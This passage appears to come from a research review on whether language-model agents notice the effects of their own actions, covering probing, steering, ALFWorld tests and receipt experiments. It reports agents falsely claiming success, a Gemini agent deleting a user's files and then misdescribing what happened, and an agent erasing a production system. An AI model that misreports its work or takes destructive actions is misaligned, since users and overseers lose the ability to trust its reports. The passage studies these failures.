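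In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the estimates decoded from the models' internal states were usually more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. Acting optimally on the decoded estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. This supports Luo and colleagues' general claim with a better control, though the researchers again calculated the optimal action themselves. The decoded estimates also gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and drifted further from ideal updating as the games went on. So even a model with a useful internal estimate may not keep it up to date.

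For the grid, the safer conclusion is that the agent chose a worse move even though its activations contained facts from which a better one was easy to compute. The same facts were in the prompt, which makes their presence in the activations less surprising.

### Changing the agent's choice

If the model uses the values that the probe reads, changing them should change the agent's choice. Luo and colleagues' probe reads values v from activations h with weights W and an offset b, so v = Wh + b. To change its reading by δv in the grid, they first used the smallest edit that does so:

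d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ δv

This had little effect on the agent's preferences. One reason is that the edit only has to produce the desired probe output. Later layers don't necessarily respond to a direction that predicts values well, as *Pretty Linear Liars* also found with ordinary least squares. Another reason is that the smallest edit may be too small. When Luo and colleagues enlarged it without changing its direction, it shifted the preferences at some layers, though not consistently.

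They then reversed the problem. Instead of asking which edit changes the probe's reading, they measured how activations change when the values change. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. They fitted a matrix B to predict the difference in activations Δh from the difference in decoded values Δv:

minimise Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

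The edit, which Luo and colleagues call Natural Value Transport, is then d = Bδv. For the shop, they compared the activations for two products on the same page. In the later layers, the edit shifted the agent's preferences more consistently than the probe's direction did. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, nor did versions that scrambled the learned relation.

In a final test, the probe picked the better action at each step and the learned edit pushed the agent towards it. In the shop, this raised Qwen-32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 tasks. The other two models gained less, with Qwen-7B rising from 0.473 to 0.501 and GPT-OSS from 0.417 to 0.458. In the grid, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for Qwen-32B. There were only 100 test maps, so the two smaller gains are six and nine more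 successes. The software also replaced any move into a known obstacle, which may account for part of the improvement.

The edit works, but maybe not by changing a value. When a cell becomes blocked, the model's activations also change in other ways, and in the later layers they increasingly reflect the move it is about to make. The learned edit may therefore encode something closer to "go right" than to "right is better". The probe was also trained on correct values that the agent never received, so the improvement shows that the activations contain enough information for an outside system to guide the agent, but not that the agent had already judged the actions correctly.

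### Science experiments and household chores

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, probed agents in two text games with more varied actions. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple experiments, such as measuring a substance's temperature and putting it in the right box. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on a shelf. The model was Llama 2 7B, now very old, further trained on expert runs of each game.

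Their probes predicted whether the agent was on course to succeed, not the state of the tomato or the thermometer. To label each step, the researchers let the agent finish the task from that point several times, averaged the rewards, and used a statistical procedure to classify the step as successful or failing. In ScienceWorld, probes at four selected layers were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of task and 50% to 100% of the time on new ones. In ALFWorld, they were right 60% to 95% of the time.

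These scores are less informative than they look. Every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 test examples per step. The probes also did best at the second step (100% in ScienceWorld and 95% in ALFWorld). In ScienceWorld, the agent had changed almost nothing by then, because its first step only acknowledges its instructions. The probes may mostly have detected which tasks were difficult.

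Kaur and colleagues also pushed the ScienceWorld agent's activations towards "success" once, at the third step. This improved its accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for other methods such as additional training. In one example, the original agent acted as if it was holding the thermometer when it wasn't and got stuck in a loop, while the adjusted agent completed the task. A study of state tracking needs to explain this kind of error, but testing for it would require a probe for whether the agent is holding the thermometer.

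### A proof that general agents contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a proof rather than probes to show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the effects of actions in its environment. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

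The proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a save command works with an unknown probability P. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must try the command 100 times and succeed at most k times, or try it 100 times and succeed more than k times.
2. Require a different first action for each alternative, so that the agent's first move reveals which one it has chosen.
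3. Repeat this for different values of k and find where the agent's choice switches.

If the command works 70% of the time, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70. The switch therefore reveals the probability. Real agents are imperfect, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

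√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07. It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the method can't work for agents that only have to get the immediate next step right, because such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing these probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Most of these assumptions fail for an agent working on files, which sees only parts of the project, produces outputs that vary from run to run, and can't restore a deleted file that has no backup. The theorem also requires a highly competent agent, whereas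 Qwen-7B usually failed to cross a 5-by-5 grid. Richens and colleagues could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from small trained agents that failed completely on some goals, but the environment had only 20 states.

Even if a language model met all the assumptions, the theorem would not show that the model keeps track of its actions. The theorem concerns the general rules of the environment, such as what a move command does to a file, rather than the current location of a particular file. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state at every step, so the agent never has to remember anything. Richens and colleagues also stress that the world model is implicit in the agent's choices, and that the proof doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan.

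*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, which seems much closer to a language model agent's situation. The extension holds as long as δ is below one half. In this version of the proof, the agent can do as well as possible by picking one of the two alternatives and then moving at random, so it needs to know the probabilities in advance but not what state it is in along the way.

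Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has. If the goal concerns only what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, if a user asks a coding agent to make the tests print "passed", the agent could do this with a completely wrong idea of where the project's files are.

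## Predicting and noticing the outcome of an action

The proofs about general agents cover only the ability to predict what an action will do. An agent also has to notice what the action did, and it can have either ability without the other. For example, a coding agent may know exactly how `mv` works but overlook the error message when a move fails. Another may read every error message but fail to predict most of the errors.

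### Predicting what comes back

Researchers usually test the first ability through next-observation prediction. A language model receives the record of a run up to some action and has to write the text that the environment will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team that makes Alibaba's Qwen models, calls a model used in this way a language world model. In the notation used so far, its prediction is

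ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

where c is a description of the environment and ô is the predicted observation.

The Qwen team tested this on 2,170 cases from seven kinds of environment, in which strong agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 had acted and received real responses. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and scored the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Predictions had to match exactly where the record determined the answer, such as a computed result, but could give any plausible value for details such as a process number. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column comes from Long and colleagues, who tested a newer model on four of the seven sets.

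| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to connected tools (MCP) | 70.1 | 54.9 | |
| Web search | 37.3 | 35.1 | |
| Terminal commands | 53.7 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Software engineering tools | 66.3 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| Android screens | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| Web pages | 51.8 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Desktop computers | 68.6 | 66.6 | |

A judge gave these scores, so 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were right. Even a large Qwen model trained for this task averaged 58.7, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4.

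The scores also don't separate ignorance of what an action does from ignorance of content the model hasn't seen. Web search scores lowest because a model can't know what is on the web today, even if it understands what a search does. It also can't know what is in a file that nobody has opened yet. The models were weakest on factual accuracy according to all three judges the Qwen team tried. To keep track of its own actions, an agent only needs to know their effects. Long and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three simulated business systems, where tools change a few well-defined records. It scored 77 for an online shop, 82 for dietary profiles and 89 for employee benefits. Much of the difficulty elsewhere may therefore come from content the model has never seen.

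### The right text and the wrong world

In another respect, these scores are too generous. After the command `mv app/settings.yaml config`, the correct prediction is an empty line whether the file was moved into a folder or renamed, so a model can get full marks without tracking where the file is. This failure would show only when a later command reads the file. Even then, each test case starts from the real record, so a wrong prediction at one step never affects the next.

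Long and colleagues let a language model's prediction errors accumulate over whole tasks. They had an agent play the household game ALFWorld with the model writing all the observations in place of the game, then replayed the agent's actions in the real game. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in the model's version, but only 3% of the same action sequences worked in the real game. When the agent played the real game from the start, it completed 93%. In ScienceWorld, it completed 92.5% of tasks in the model's version and 45% on replay.

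In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command `put`, which the real game doesn't accept. The model's output described the action as successful, and all its later output was consistent with the box being in its new place. Nearly every ALFWorld task ends with placing an object somewhere, so this one misunderstanding could account for many of the failed replays, and the 3% doesn't mean that the model was wrong about most actions. It does show that the world a model describes can be consistent and easy to predict from one step to the next and still differ from the real one.

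*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar mistake. A model predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle, but the game's actual response was "Nothing happens." The model had records of similar actions, but they didn't help it recognise that this one was impossible. In both examples, the model predicted that the action would succeed, which is the usual result. Predicting the usual result scores well on average, but it is a poor way to track the world because the unusual results are the ones that leave an agent with a false belief.

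Even an imperfect prediction could help an agent notice a failure. The agent could compare the text it expected with the text it received and stop when they differ. Event segmentation theory similarly holds that people rebuild their picture of a scene when their predictions fail. This check would work for the soap bottle but not for the settings file, and it requires the agent to use the returned text when choosing its next action.

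### A game that hardly requires looking

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses ALFWorld to test whether agents keep track of how their actions change the world. Trained agents complete about 90% of ALFWorld's tasks, which seems to require attention to what happens. To put a clean bowl in a cabinet, for example, an agent has to find a bowl, pick it up, wash it and carry it to the right place.

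Chen and Chen first wrote a script that does this almost blindly. It works as follows:

1. Rank the kinds of furniture by how often they held the target object in the training games.
2. Visit them in that order, opening whatever is closed.
3. At each stop, check one fact, which is whether the target is there.
4. Once it is, carry out a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean and place.

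In one game, the script searches cabinets 6 and 5 for a bowl, finds it in cabinet 4, and finishes in ten steps. It solved all 134 games in rooms not used for training, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program supplied with ALFWorld, which can read the game's hidden state, solved 90.3%.

Besides the room descriptions, the trained agents receive a list of allowed actions at every step. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A second version of the script that reads only this list also solved all 134 games.

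Chen and Chen degraded the two sources separately to find out which one an agent relies on. They either emptied every observation or added false "take" entries to the list for every piece of furniture. They call the whole set of tests LOOKOUT. The table shows the percentage of the 134 games solved by the scripts and by the strongest of six agents, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning.

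| | Script that reads observations | Script that reads the list | Strongest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 100 | 100 | 91.8 |
| Observations emptied | | | 74.6 |
| False entries in the list | 100 | 18.7 | 83.6 |
| Both changes | | | 23.9 |
| Some actions fail | 33.6 | | 87.3 |

Either source was enough for the agent to succeed, but it needed at least one. A success rate of 91.8% is therefore weak evidence that it was following the descriptions of what happened.

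### When the game answers "Nothing happens."

Chen and Chen also made small edits to single steps. They took 1,376 situations from the expert program's games and changed something that should alter the agent's next action. They removed the target object, for instance, or added it where it had been absent. They measured the response as

R = σ · [p(A | edited input) − p(A | original input)]

where A is the action that the edit makes right or wrong. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that responds fully gets 1 and one that ignores the edit gets 0.

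They estimated these probabilities from eight answers per input. If an agent takes the bowl in all eight answers when the bowl is in the cabinet, and in two of eight after an edit removes it, then R = −(0.25 − 1) = 0.75. The strongest agent averaged 0.69 across four kinds of edit when the observation and the list changed together, so it did generally react to its surroundings.

In one kind of edit, the agent had just successfully taken, heated, cooled or cleaned something, and Chen and Chen replaced the game's confirmation with "Nothing happens." The strongest agent scored 0.03 on these edits, or about three changed answers in a hundred. Four of the other five agents also scored below 0.1, and the fifth scored 0.30.

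In the final test, each action on an object had a 30% chance of failing. Chen and Chen call these failures silent, but the game did return the message "Nothing happens," without giving a reason. A task with three such actions has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of avoiding any failure, and the script that never checks its results solved 33.6% of the games. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any action that returned this message, the script again solved every game, with fewer than two extra steps on average.

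The strongest agent retried a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, yet it solved 87.3% of the games. It discovered most failures indirectly. For example, if it had failed to pick up the bowl, the list of allowed actions at the sink didn't include cleaning it, so the agent had to go back. Going back added 7.4 steps per game. An environment that blocks the next step can therefore make up for an agent that doesn't read the result of the last one. A shell often doesn't block the next step. If a command renames the settings file to `config` instead of moving it into a folder, every later command that doesn't touch the file will still work.

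The result is limited because all six agents are small models from 2024, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and are given only the last two steps of their history. The short history makes it harder to recover later in a game, but it doesn't explain the score of 0.03, because the message in that test was in the current observation.

The agents' training better explains why they didn't retry. In the normal game, an action that has no effect the first time will have none the second time either, so they had no reason to learn to retry. Chen and Chen acknowledge that the agents may fail only because they had never encountered failures that a retry could fix, and suggest testing this by training an agent on games that include them. But a lack of practice at retrying doesn't explain why the agents mostly took the same next action they would have taken if the failed one had worked.

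The message an agent gets after a failed action can be vague. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that had to put a clean cloth on a countertop but picked up a hand towel first. It could carry only one object, so when it found the cloth and tried to take it, the game returned "Nothing happens." The game returns the same message for nonsensical actions, and the agent kept trying to take one object after another. It needed to infer from its own earlier action that its hand was full.

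### Larger agents and reasoning agents

No one seems to have published the same test on large models, but several studies come close. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into a tool call in each run, using three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair reasoned before it acted. Three of the four types of fault produced an error message, such as a timeout. The fourth silently changed the returned value, for example by dropping an item from a list or altering a number by 20% to 60%.

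The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a wrong value, and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. Compared with their counterparts, the reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and were no more likely to end in the right state.

If "Nothing happens." counts as an error message, these figures suggest that larger agents would do far better in LOOKOUT than the small ones did. The wrong values test something different, because there the action took effect and only the report was false, whereas in LOOKOUT the action failed and the game reported the failure. Some of the altered values also contradicted nothing the agent knew, so it could not have detected them.

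The comparison between reasoning and other models is weaker, because Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a fairer scale for actions that change nothing. An agent gets two points if it explicitly recognises the failure and adapts, one if it adapts without mentioning the failure, and none if it continues as though the action had worked. The reasoning models changed course more readily, so they might have earned some points for that on this scale.

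Real services also return misleading results. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. They got 28,417 results when they wrote the size as "51,200", with a comma, and 160,884 when they wrote it as "51-200". Leaving the size out also gave 160,884, so the service had evidently ignored the hyphenated version. Every response carried the normal success code. An agent could detect the problem only by knowing roughly what to expect or by trying a second query.

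*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It realised this one step later and eventually returned to the airline's site. Agents based on two Claude models and Kimi K2.5 recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

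When agents recognised an error, they usually did so about one step after making it. This timing covers only errors from which the agent later recovered, so it excludes errors the agent never noticed, which matter most for judging whether agents register what they do.

The most recent models do well with explicit faults. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents created an issue and a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while some requests failed or lost their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every case in which recovery was possible and the result was recorded. The much older GPT-4o mini reached the right final state in 72 of 96 runs under the same conditions. However, the agents had less to work out than they would in ordinary use, because the harness retried some failed requests itself and prevented duplicates, and the prompt supplied the exact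 text to write.

Agents also overlook useful surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted task solutions in the agents' environments. In over 90% of attempts in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, they saw documentation of a command that returns the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have regarded using the command as cheating, so inattention may not be the only reason the figure is low.

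### Repeating a call that has just failed

Some agents make the opposite mistake to the one in LOOKOUT and repeat an action that can't work. *Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, examines this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a call that is bound to fail, for example because an argument is missing, Gumaan compared the probability that the model writes it before and after the failure enters the record:

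G = log p(call | record before) − log p(call | record with the call and its error)

If the model learned from the error, the failed call would become less likely and G would be positive. G was negative for all six models, meaning the call became more likely. In simulated office tasks, G averaged −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about −1 per token of the call, so the odds of each token nearly tripled on average. When the choice was limited to four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

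Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral line saying only that the call had been recorded. This separates the effect of having the call in the record from the effect of learning that it failed:

−G = effect of the call's presence + effect of the error message

For the largest model, the total increase of 13.9 consists of 11.7 from the presence of the call, which the model tended to copy, and 2.2 from the error message. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the error message slightly reduced repetition, but the effect of copying was much larger.

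Such a change in probability doesn't always lead a model to repeat the call. When the models wrote their most likely next call, they copied the failed one exactly in 19% of cases on average. Nearly all of these copies came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, while two of the other three models never repeated it.

Gumaan also let one small Qwen model work on tasks freely. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed calls from the record raised this to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely action and now saw exactly the same text as before the failure. Blocking the exact failed call during generation reduced repeats to 8% but didn't increase the number of tasks the model completed.

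The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan tested no models above 1.7 billion parameters. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, so the line is very weak evidence about larger models.

Larger models do repeat themselves, though the evidence is less controlled. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash often repeated a call that had failed or returned nothing. On two question-answering benchmarks, it repeated at least one identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time, compared with 2% to 6% when it planned the whole sequence in advance. Kraishan found three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of runs. These results are compatible, because the first measure requires only one repetition and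 Kraishan's faults disappeared after one call.

Agents may also copy good habits from the record of an earlier task. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents worked with tools that had changed since the earlier task. When agents had done that task themselves, they checked the stored result after the first change in 30% of runs. When the researchers wrote the earlier task instead, the figure was 84% if it included such a check and 17% if it did not.

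*The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that an invalid call may add text to the history (r) without changing the environment (s). An ideal agent would use that text only to learn about s, but these models can also copy it.

### Opposite mistakes with the same cause

Carrying on after a failure and repeating a failed call look like opposite faults, but both can occur when the reported result has little influence on the next action:

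p(next action | record, success reported) ≈ p(next action | record, failure reported)

Chen and Chen tested this by replacing a confirmation with "Nothing happens." Gumaan tested it by pairing the same call with either an error or a success message. Reporting a failure instead of a success changed the log-probability of repeating the call by −0.5 to 2.9 nats, depending on the model. The mere presence of the call raised it by 9 to 22 nats.

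If the result of an action doesn't influence the agent, something else determines its next step. The ALFWorld agents had learned a routine of taking an object and then cleaning it, so they went on to the sink empty-handed. Gumaan's models had no such routine for their office tasks, and the call they had just written influenced them most.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two studies used different models and tasks. It also doesn't explain every repeated call. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a file search tool stopped working partway through a run and began returning empty results. Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling it with different search terms, reasoning that the file might have a slightly different name. The model had noticed the empty results but attributed them to the search terms instead of the tool.

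A fixed rule can't correct both mistakes, because the right response depends on why an action failed. An agent should repeat a request that timed out, correct one with a missing argument, and check the environment if it doesn't know whether the action took effect. A good test would mix actions that fail once with actions that fail every time, because only an agent that uses the results could do well on both. An agent that always retries would get stuck on the actions that fail every time, and one that never retries would miss those that work on the second try.

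## When an agent's record, the world and its report disagree

Even an agent that reads every result can end up telling its user something false. Suppose it reports that the settings file is now in the folder `config`, and the file isn't there. At least three things could have gone wrong:

- The record is wrong. The tool returned a success message, although the move never took effect.
- The agent misread a correct record. The tool returned an error, and the agent carried on as if the move had worked.
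- The report doesn't match the record. The agent never ran the move command but told the user that it had.

The user reads the same false sentence in all three cases, but the causes differ. An agent that overlooks an error has lost track of the world. An agent that believes a false success message has tracked the world as well as it could from its record, though it could have checked the folder. An agent that reports work it never did may have tracked the world accurately all along.

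### A folder that did not exist

The Gemini case is one of the better documented failures of this kind because Anuraag Gupta published an account and what appears to be the full session log. The AI Incident Database dates it to 21 July 2025. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly said it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The first step failed, but the agent went on to the second.

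As in the settings example, the first move may have renamed a file instead of moving it. Each later move to the same destination would then have overwritten the previous file, which would explain why only one of Gupta's files survived.

In its closing message, reproduced in a copy of a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves that followed as successful. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated the explanation afterwards from the same record it had relied on when it made the mistake. The record contained no direct sign of the failure if the command really returned nothing, but if the command returned an error, the agent misread it. The moves may well have returned success, since renaming a file is a valid operation.

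The agent was also wrong in its closing message, where it wrote that the files were in an unknown location. Most of them no longer existed. The agent had noticed that something had gone badly wrong but hadn't worked out what its commands had done.

Fortune (2026) reports a later incident in which a user named Grigorev asked an agent to clean up duplicates of a system, and it erased the real production system instead. A setup mistake on a new laptop had given the automation wrong information about which was which. Paying closer attention to its own earlier commands might not have helped the agent.

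### Correcting the record but not the world

Sinha and colleagues found that models tend to make more mistakes when their record contains earlier ones, which may be a reason for a harness to clean mistakes out of the record. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the record is clean but the effects of the mistake remain.

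The researchers' main benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, gives an agent a grid to fill in, such as a weekly plan. The agent uses tools to find the right entry for each empty square, such as a meal or a venue, and commits it. The researchers saved 319 states, each from two thirds of the way through a task in which the agent had already committed a wrong entry. They then restored each state and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over for up to 24 steps. A different model had done the earlier work.

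All four conditions used the same grid, with the same wrong entry, and only the record differed. Pakhomov and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished squares (usually three) that held the right entry at the end. A square with a wrong entry counted as unfinished.

| Record given to the new model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
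| Unedited, plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right entry | 65.8% |
| The mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had committed the right entry | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty note. Rewriting the step lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the unedited record, although the rewritten step, like the truthful note, contained the right entry. The rewritten step also made the square look finished, which gave the new model no reason to go back to it. If models simply copied values from their record, much as Gumaan's small models copied failed calls, the rewritten step should have helped.

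This explanation covers only the 2.3 of the 6.4 lost points that come from the square in question. The other 4.1 come from squares that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them. More runs used up all their steps with the rewritten step (80%) than with the truthful note (60%). However, the step limit did not create the gap between the two edits, because the gap was already slightly larger after six steps, when almost every run was still going.

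Most of the note's benefit came from giving the models the right entry. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the right entry raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 points for the full note. A note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right entry had no clear effect. So there is little sign that a better account of what had happened helped the models by itself.

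The note and the rewritten step differ in source as well as accuracy. The note arrived as a message from the user, whereas the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action, and models may pay more attention to a user's correction. To separate the effects of source and accuracy, the researchers would have to add a false note from the user and a truthful correction within the agent's own steps.

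Agents also finish with errors in the world when nobody edits anything. In the 1,350 original runs, the agent declared the task done 1,074 times. In 393 of those runs (37%), the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. These receipts were accurate, because the tool had stored exactly what the agent asked it to. A receipt is evidence only that an action took effect, so an agent could keep perfect track of its changes and still finish with a wrong grid.

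### True and false receipts

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the world as well as the record. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing Python code. They had GPT-5.5 start 65 tasks and stopped each one at the first successful change to the apps' data that left the task unfinished.

They then varied the database and the receipt independently. The database was in its state from either before or after the change, and the receipt was either the original success message or an error stating that "no application data was changed". GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations, with 260 runs per combination between them. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

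| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28.46% (74 runs) | 48.85% (127 runs) |
| Failure receipt | 45.38% (118 runs) | 38.46% (100 runs) |

A success receipt cost the models 17 points when it was false and gained them 10 points when it was true. The interaction measures how much the effect of the receipt depends on the world:

I = (48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) = 27.31 percentage points

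The run counts give the exact figure, 71/260, or 27.3 points. The same calculation with whole percentages gives (49 − 38) − (28 − 45) = 28, so the one-point difference comes from rounding. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 97.5% interval from 14 to 42 points.

The models succeeded in 45% to 49% of runs when the receipt was true, whether or not the change was in the database, and less often when the receipt was false. An agent that always checked the database before continuing would do equally well with true and false receipts, so these models must have relied considerably on the receipts. The small ALFWorld agents had the opposite weakness, since they hardly reacted to a message that their action had failed.

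The models did not rely on the receipts alone. After a success receipt, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was absent and in 10% when it was present. The records in the two cases were identical at the start, so the models must have later found evidence that the change was missing. False failure receipts led to duplicates. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

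Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. Of the eight models now tested, seven showed a reliably positive interaction at the 95% level and six at the stricter 97.5% level. The interaction reached 62 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception was GPT-4o mini, at 2 points. It repeated the request in more than half of its runs whatever the receipt and the database contained, so its low figure does not reflect careful checking of the database.

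The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. A real success message sometimes includes useful details, such as the identifier of a sent email, and these may account for part of its benefit. A similar experiment on AgentCE-Bench found a much smaller interaction of 3.9 points, which was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers also had to create the false receipts, because all 72 changes reported as successful in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect. Real services are sometimes less reliable, like the commercial database that ignored a search filter and returned a success code.

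### Claims of success that fail the check

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but fails the task's check. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, with models from eight families. In 1,730 of them, the agent did not leave the environment in the required state. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as claims of success. Phrases such as "I cannot" counted as admissions of failure, as did a transfer to a human.

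| | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The 616 false successes make up 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

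Advani also examined 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent had recorded a status for its task. The status was "success" in 75.8% of them. The models in these runs date from 2024 or earlier, and the figure leaves out the many runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Because it covers only failed runs, it also doesn't measure what share of all claims of success were false.

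Advani hypothesizes that the drop to 3% in telecom occurs because agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the environment. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on it and check its state, for example by testing whether the phone works. But telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes. The sorting method may also contribute to the drop. Advani's patterns detect phrases such as a refund "has been processed", which an agent has less reason to write after guiding a customer through the phone's settings.

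Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agent in each τ²-bench run had completed its task, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. With that message included, the same judge scored 0.58, so the agent's confident ending probably misled it. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help much.

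These judges are no longer among the best models, and newer ones may do better. Still, their result bears on what the agents could have known, because they read the same conversations and tool results that the agents had in their records and usually couldn't tell that the task had failed. The conversations did contain clues, since a simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks. But a classifier can learn which phrases tend to go with failure without checking any of the agent's changes.

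Advani reports an even lower best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but that score is very weak evidence of how well the judges work. The test compared false successes with admitted failures. Neither group had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and score 0.5.

### What a false success can mean

It is tempting to read these rates as a measure of how often agents lose track of the world. The labels don't support that. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to move a booking to Tuesday. All of the following could end with the message "Your booking has been successfully changed":

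- The agent moved the booking to Thursday because it confused two flights.
- The agent moved it to Tuesday, but the airline's rules did not allow the change.
- The agent's request failed, and the agent overlooked the error.
- The agent never sent the request.

In the first two cases, the message is literally true because the agent did change the booking, and it may know exactly what it changed. Advani defines false success as a claim about an action that did not occur, but the sorting rule uses only the final outcome and the wording of the last message, so it would also label these cases false successes. A hand check of 200 failures confirmed 91.5% of the labels. If the check compared each claim with the agent's tool calls, this suggests that such cases are fairly rare. But it doesn't show how often the agent overlooked an error and how often it never acted.

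In the AppWorld runs, the best predictors of false success were long series of requests that only read data, such as repeatedly looking up payment transactions, followed by a claim that the task was done. If an agent changed nothing, its false claim can't be explained by losing track of its changes. It may instead have misunderstood what the task required, or given up without admitting it.

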